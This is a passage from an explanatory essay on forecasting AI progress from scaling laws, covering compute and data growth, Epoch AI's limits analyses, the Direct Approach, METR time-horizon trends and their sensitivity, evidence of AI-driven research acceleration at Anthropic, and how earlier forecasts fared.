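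Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models because they have enough capacity to learn from worse text. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would force them to repeat what remained. But the experiment leaves out one of the main benefits of newer collections, their much larger size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it would have had to repeat OpenWebText more than 150 times.

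The 3.7-fold gain from models probably understates their importance too. Patel and Han point out that much research on models has made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. Runs at $10^{19}$ FLOP rarely need these techniques. Their comparison also begins in 2019, after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that this switch was the largest gain in the longer record.

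The size of the data effect is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a 10-fold gain for their new dataset. The difference between the factors of 3 and 12 could be due to the compute budgets, the benchmarks or the particular datasets. Training models on the 2019 and 2025 collections with the same recipe at several larger budgets, and scoring them on a wider set of tasks, would show whether better data shift the curve or change its exponent.

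## Projecting scaling trends into the future

Because a scaling law has no time variable, a forecast for a particular year also needs assumptions about how fast developers will increase compute and improve their methods. If some measure of ability $H$ grows as effective compute to the power $k$, and each year compute grows by a factor $g_C$ and algorithmic efficiency by a factor $g_A$, then

$$\frac{H_{\text{next year}}}{H_{\text{this year}}} = (g_C\,g_A)^{k}$$

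For METR's time horizon, the results of Ho and colleagues give a $k$ of roughly 0.62. With efficiency growing 3-fold a year, which is only one of many estimates, the growth of compute makes a large difference:

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 5.0-fold | 157 days |
| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | 228 days |
| None | 2.0-fold | 371 days |

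The last row is probably too optimistic. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so efficiency would also grow more slowly if budgets stopped rising.

### How fast the inputs have grown

Sevilla and Roldán (2024), at Epoch AI, estimated that the training compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI has also estimated that the datasets for language models doubled about every six months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used data on about 500 AI computing clusters from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while their cost and power use doubled every year.

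The ratio of compute per training run to the computing power of the largest clusters grew about 1.8-fold each year. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer, using more of a cluster for one run, or doing the arithmetic at lower precision, but each of these has a limit. If longer training made up the whole difference, a three-month run would lengthen to ten months after two years and to more than two and a half years after four.

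These figures are already old. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute, so outsiders can't check whether the trend has continued.

### What could end the growth

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4. They found that electric power and chip production were the tightest limits, and they expected a single site to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts by then. Pilz and colleagues extended their own trends to 2030 and projected a leading cluster that would have two million chips, cost 200 billion dollars and need 9 gigawatts. A cluster like that would probably have to be spread over several sites.

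Cost also becomes a limit a few years later. If the price of a cluster kept doubling every year after 2030, one would cost 6.4 trillion dollars in 2035, about a fifth of the current yearly output of the United States. Spending could reach that level only if AI had already transformed the economy, so extending the trend to 2035 means assuming much of what the forecast is meant to show.

Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that the stock of usable public human text is about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Marin planned to train its largest model on 18 trillion tokens, about a seventeenth of the central estimate. Datasets would grow from that size to the central estimate in about two years at their historical rate, or in nearly four if tokens grew only as the square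 root of compute, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Repeating the text a few times would delay the shortage, and so would synthetic data if it works well enough.

Both Epoch AI analyses date from 2024, and developers have built a great deal since. The analyses are therefore better evidence about which limits will constrain scaling first than about the year when that will happen.

### From a loss law to a date

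The Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI published in 2023, is the most literal attempt to turn a loss law into a date. It starts from the idea that a model could do an expert's written work if nobody could tell its writing from the expert's. Suppose a perfect judge knows both the model's probabilities and the true ones. Each token of human text then adds, on average, $L - E$ nats to the logarithm of the odds that a human wrote it. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs about

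$$K = \frac{\ln 10}{L - E}$$

tokens. With Epoch AI's refitted constants, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.156, so the judge would need only about 15 tokens. For a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.00023.

The compute law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss, and a forecast of spending and efficiency gives the year when that much compute should be available. The refitted constants put the required compute at about $4 \times 10^{39}$ FLOP, while the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give about $10^{43}$. Both estimates are more than $10^{18}$ times the compute of the largest run behind the fit, which used roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

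Human judges are much worse than the perfect judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs. If people need 50 times as many tokens, the compute requirement drops from $4 \times 10^{39}$ to about $10^{30}$ FLOP. They present the result as an upper bound, since a model might do the work without imitating human text perfectly, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the loss law holds at such large amounts of compute.

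The uncertainty in the floor, $E$, is also larger than the gap the calculation depends on. Even with the slowdown factor of 50, the target reducible loss is only about 0.012, while the standard error of Epoch AI's estimate of $E$ is 0.03. The calculation is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but I wouldn't put much weight on any year it produces.

### How the choice of window changes the forecast

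Most calendar forecasts skip the loss law and extend a measured ability directly. The best-known series is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. For each model, METR fits the probability of success on a task that takes people a time $t$:

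$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of $h$ against release date.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column below applies each rate for two years, starting from the 320-minute time horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in METR's table.

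| Models released since | Doubling time, days | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from under two working weeks to most of a working year, depending only on which older models are included in the fit. For the middle window alone, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to anywhere from 113-fold to 23-fold growth over two years.

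The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. The January release enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which nearly triples the two-year forecast. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the frontier moved during 2025.

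Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, so a trend line fitted to data from 2024 onward probably includes some fast growth that won't recur.

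The flat stretch can't be the whole explanation for the faster growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Both models came after the flat stretch, and the increase between them implies a doubling time of about 113 days. Two models with wide error bars are weak evidence, but they suggest that growth was still faster than the long-run trend.

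### When models outgrow the tasks

In March, METR (2026) removed a penalty on $\beta$ that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but barely changed the trend. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days.

The same analysis, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, exposed a larger weakness. No task in the suite took people more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had to estimate the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, little data constrained the upper end of the curve, so seemingly unrelated choices moved the result:

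- Pretending that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon to 9 hours. Better results on easy tasks gave a worse score because they allowed a steeper curve.
- Leaving out the public tasks lowered it to about 7 hours.
- Adjusting for errors in the task lengths lowered it by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. In January, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors similarly said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned that the suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

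METR says it fits an exponential rather than an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Estimating a loss floor from training runs that cover a narrow range of scales is difficult for the same reason. This difficulty is a good reason not to fit a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that progress will continue without one.

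On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities still follow an exponential trend, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

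### Whether to extrapolate the acceleration

The strongest evidence for a real acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times.

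METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, a forecast that extends the recent rate could be too low, because better models would speed up the work on their successors. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR rejected other causes because faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not have sustained it for so long. METR also saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this.

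Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the report leaves out too much. The published caveats include that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 25% faster than in those years, the speed-up would shrink from 1.9 to 1.5.

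The public evidence is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no faster trend afterwards. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, answers that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't determine how much AI contributed, so it doesn't rule out METR's estimate of 80%.

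Growth that accelerates because a developer shifts compute from one use to another can't keep accelerating that way for long. If reinforcement learning went from 1% to 50% of a developer's compute, the amount it used would grow by a factor of 50 on top of the growth in the total budget. Raising its share further could at most double that amount.

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks differ too much from real work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while extrapolations of METR's trend give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than in those extrapolations.

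The required success rate has a lot to do with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's curve through these two points for each month gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
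|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The task length that agents can complete with 50% success doubles about every five months, close to METR's longer-run trends. At 80% success it hardly changes, because agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially for the 80% figures, which lie well outside the measured range. Still, the same data can support a fast or a slow trend depending on the success rate chosen, and the slow one matters more for forecasting when agents will work without close supervision.

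For the next year, a doubling time of around four months seems a more defensible starting point for METR-style tasks than 89 days, though growth could be faster if AI assistance compounds. Applying this estimate to research work in general would require a separate measurement.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The experts gave an average probability of 8.6% that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other benchmarks.

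Forecasts based on fitted trends have not always been accurate. One group used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the length of task that models could do without writing out intermediate steps. Their median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that the new model could probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of the trend, though their tasks were almost too easy to measure it.

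Forecasts of real work have erred in the other direction. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, overestimated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. But Mowshowitz considers the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the same scenario, so whether *AI 2027* looks too fast or too slow depends on which prediction is checked.

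Forecasters still disagree despite the new evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 below 50%, and says this is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case the recent acceleration was real. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The task suite she had in mind can't reliably measure a 24-hour horizon, so scoring the forecast will depend on the longer tasks that METR has since added,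 which may change what the suite measures as well as extend its range.
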